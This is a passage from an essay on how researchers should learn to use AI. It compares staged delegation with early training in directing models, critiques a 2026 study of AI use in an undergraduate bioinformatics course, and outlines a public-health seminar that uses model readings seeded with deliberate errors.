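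Another weakness is that the stages run in only one direction. A researcher who is competent at 28 and then delegates for fifteen years may no longer be competent at 43, so regular unaided work would have to continue after researchers get permission to delegate.

Staged permissions also require supervisors to know what their students are doing. Times Higher Education's *Two-thirds of universities report AI use among doctoral students* (2026) describes a survey of 217 European universities. Nearly a quarter did not know how much their doctoral candidates used AI, and 38% were writing rules about it for the first time.

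### Learning to direct a model

Lin and Sohail would bring models into training much earlier. They want researchers to learn three "meta-skills". Strategic direction means deciding what to delegate and framing the request well, for example by asking for four fundamentally different experiments instead of one. Critical discernment means recognising errors in output that sounds authoritative. Systematic calibration means accepting, correcting or rejecting output by the standards of the field.

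Lin and Sohail recognise that discernment depends on knowing the subject, so it is hard to teach to beginners. They propose starting with warning signs that beginners can spot with little specialist knowledge, such as invented references, contradictions and impossible statistics. Beginners would then work on model output alongside experts, later learn to combine the three skills, and finally use them in their own research.

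This plan is also untested, and its first stage may be going out of date. As models improve, they make fewer errors that a beginner can spot, and a larger share of the remaining errors will take an expert to find. Working beside an expert looks more promising, because the beginner can watch the expert notice what the beginner missed. Lin and Sohail also suggest that researchers audit their own habits, treating substantial revision of a model's output as a sign of discernment and superficial acceptance as a sign of dependency. But good output needs little revision, so a researcher with an excellent model would look dependent by this measure.

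People who practise judgement with AI may not get better at judging without it. Zaccagnino and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which people became better at recognising misinformation while talking to an AI, but showed no lasting improvement without it. Their letter, written by 36 early-career geoscientists and published in November, focuses mainly on institutions. They welcome AI for coding, writing and translation, but warn that juniors could get less practice under supervision if institutions use it mainly to do work that juniors usually do. They want universities to reward mentoring and to use oral discussion at every level, from school examinations to academic appointments. They also want some tasks done without AI, and alternatives for people unsuited to oral tests.

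Heidari and Mohseni would have researchers wait until they are competent before delegating work to AI, while Lin and Sohail would have them delegate as part of becoming competent. A trial could settle much of this disagreement by giving some students a model from the first week and others only after they passed a test, then comparing both groups' unaided work a year later. The geoscientists' proposals would be useful whichever group did better, because both forms of training need mentors who have time for them.

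### A research course with AI at every stage

*Generative AI Expands the Intellectual Reach of Course Based Undergraduate Research Experiences* (Babar, Davin and Dornburg, August 2026) offers some support for using AI from the start. The study covered three terms of an introductory bioinformatics course in which small teams of undergraduates worked on their own research questions and could use AI as much or as little as they liked.

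Babar and colleagues conclude that students became more capable with AI and more competent as researchers at the same time. One student asked a model to explain biological terms as if to a third grader, then read the papers. A business student who hardly knew how to program used AI to write code. Another student used a statistical model to find a pattern in her team's data after ChatGPT had failed to identify it clearly. One student decided that she had to go back to the literature if she couldn't judge an answer.

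The study describes how AI use and critical judgement coexisted in a well-supported course. It can't show that AI made the students more competent, or how much more competent they became, because it had no comparison group and no test of unaided work. The presentations, interviews and final written assignments all came late in the course, so the evidence of change rests largely on students' memories of how they worked before. The final assignment also required students to criticise AI-written text, which may explain why they sounded critical. Most people know more about research after a term of doing it, so any gain in competence may not be due to AI.

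The 18 participants were volunteers from one honours section, and the researchers included the course instructor and a former student. Babar and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and warn that the results don't support unrestricted access to AI without similar teaching. They are less cautious in saying that every team developed a distinct question, since two of the three teams in spring 2026 tested whether demographic bias affects how AI identifies disease-related gene variants in simulated data.

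What some students learned also depended on how their team divided the work. A biology student with no programming experience had ChatGPT generate all his code, according to a teammate. He may have learned a lot about biology, but the study provides no evidence that he learned to program.

### A one-term seminar on particular cases

The following seminar illustrates how a teacher could combine these methods to train attention to particular cases. Tests partly support some of its parts, but nobody has tested the whole seminar. Ten public-health students meet for two hours a week for twelve weeks, spending three meetings on each of four cases.

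The first case is invented. Mr K., a 58-year-old man with diabetes, has missed four clinic appointments in a row. The students get the appointment log, the receptionist's notes and a ten-minute recording of an interview with him, but no summary.

At the first meeting, the students spend an hour with the material, then each write a page on why Mr K. stays away, how sure they are and what would change their mind. They hand it in before leaving. One student writes that Mr K. is afraid of bad news, because he says in the interview that some days he would rather not know.

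In the first hour of the second meeting, the students look for facts that their interpretations don't explain. The log shows that Mr K. came early for an eye test in the same building. The test looks for damage from diabetes, so if fear explained his missed appointments, it should have kept him away from this one too. The eye test was on a Tuesday, and all four missed appointments were on Thursdays. On the recording, he mentions that his granddaughter is a handful when her nursery is shut. Nobody knows whether it shuts on Thursdays, so the student notes this as a question for him.

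The teacher then hands out a model's reading, with reasons and quotations. It also gives fear as the explanation, but the teacher has added a false claim that Mr K. missed the eye test as well. The students know that some of the term's model readings will contain a planted error, but not which ones. They note what they would change in their own reading and why before the teacher reveals the error.

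In the third meeting, each student explains their reading for five minutes and answers questions for another five, with the original material but without AI. This takes 100 minutes for ten students.

| Part of the seminar | Failure it targets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Raw material before any summary | Missing what a summary leaves out | Proposed only |
| Written reading before the model's | Anchoring | Tested, with mixed results |
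| Search for what does not fit | Settling on the first explanation | A similar exercise tested in psychology |
| Model's reading with planted errors | Complacency | Tested on a simulator, not with language models |
| Defence without AI | Accepting what one cannot explain | Proposed only |

In a psychology experiment published in 1984 by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston, people with strong views on capital punishment judged research about it. Telling them to be fair did little to reduce their bias. It helped more to have them ask themselves whether they would have judged the same study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction.

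At least one of the four cases should be ordinary, with no planted error and an obvious reading that is correct. Otherwise the students may learn to expect a trick every time and start seeing exceptions where there are none, like the clinicians who overrode Meehl's formulas. The folders should also contain plenty of irrelevant documents, so that the students have to notice for themselves which ones matter.

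The teacher could roughly judge whether the seminar works by comparing the pages students write at the first meeting on the first case with those they write at the first meeting on the last case, since they write both without AI. Half the students would take these two cases in the opposite order, because one may be easier, and a colleague would score the pages without knowing which each student wrote first. With ten students, this comparison would detect only a large improvement. Several universities running the seminar together could learn more, especially if some groups saw the model's reading before writing their own.

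The seminar requires 24 hours of teaching, real material, permission from the people in it, and a model that the university allows to process confidential interviews. Each student studies only four cases closely, while Flyvbjerg thinks experts draw on thousands, so most of the practice would still have to come from the students' own research.
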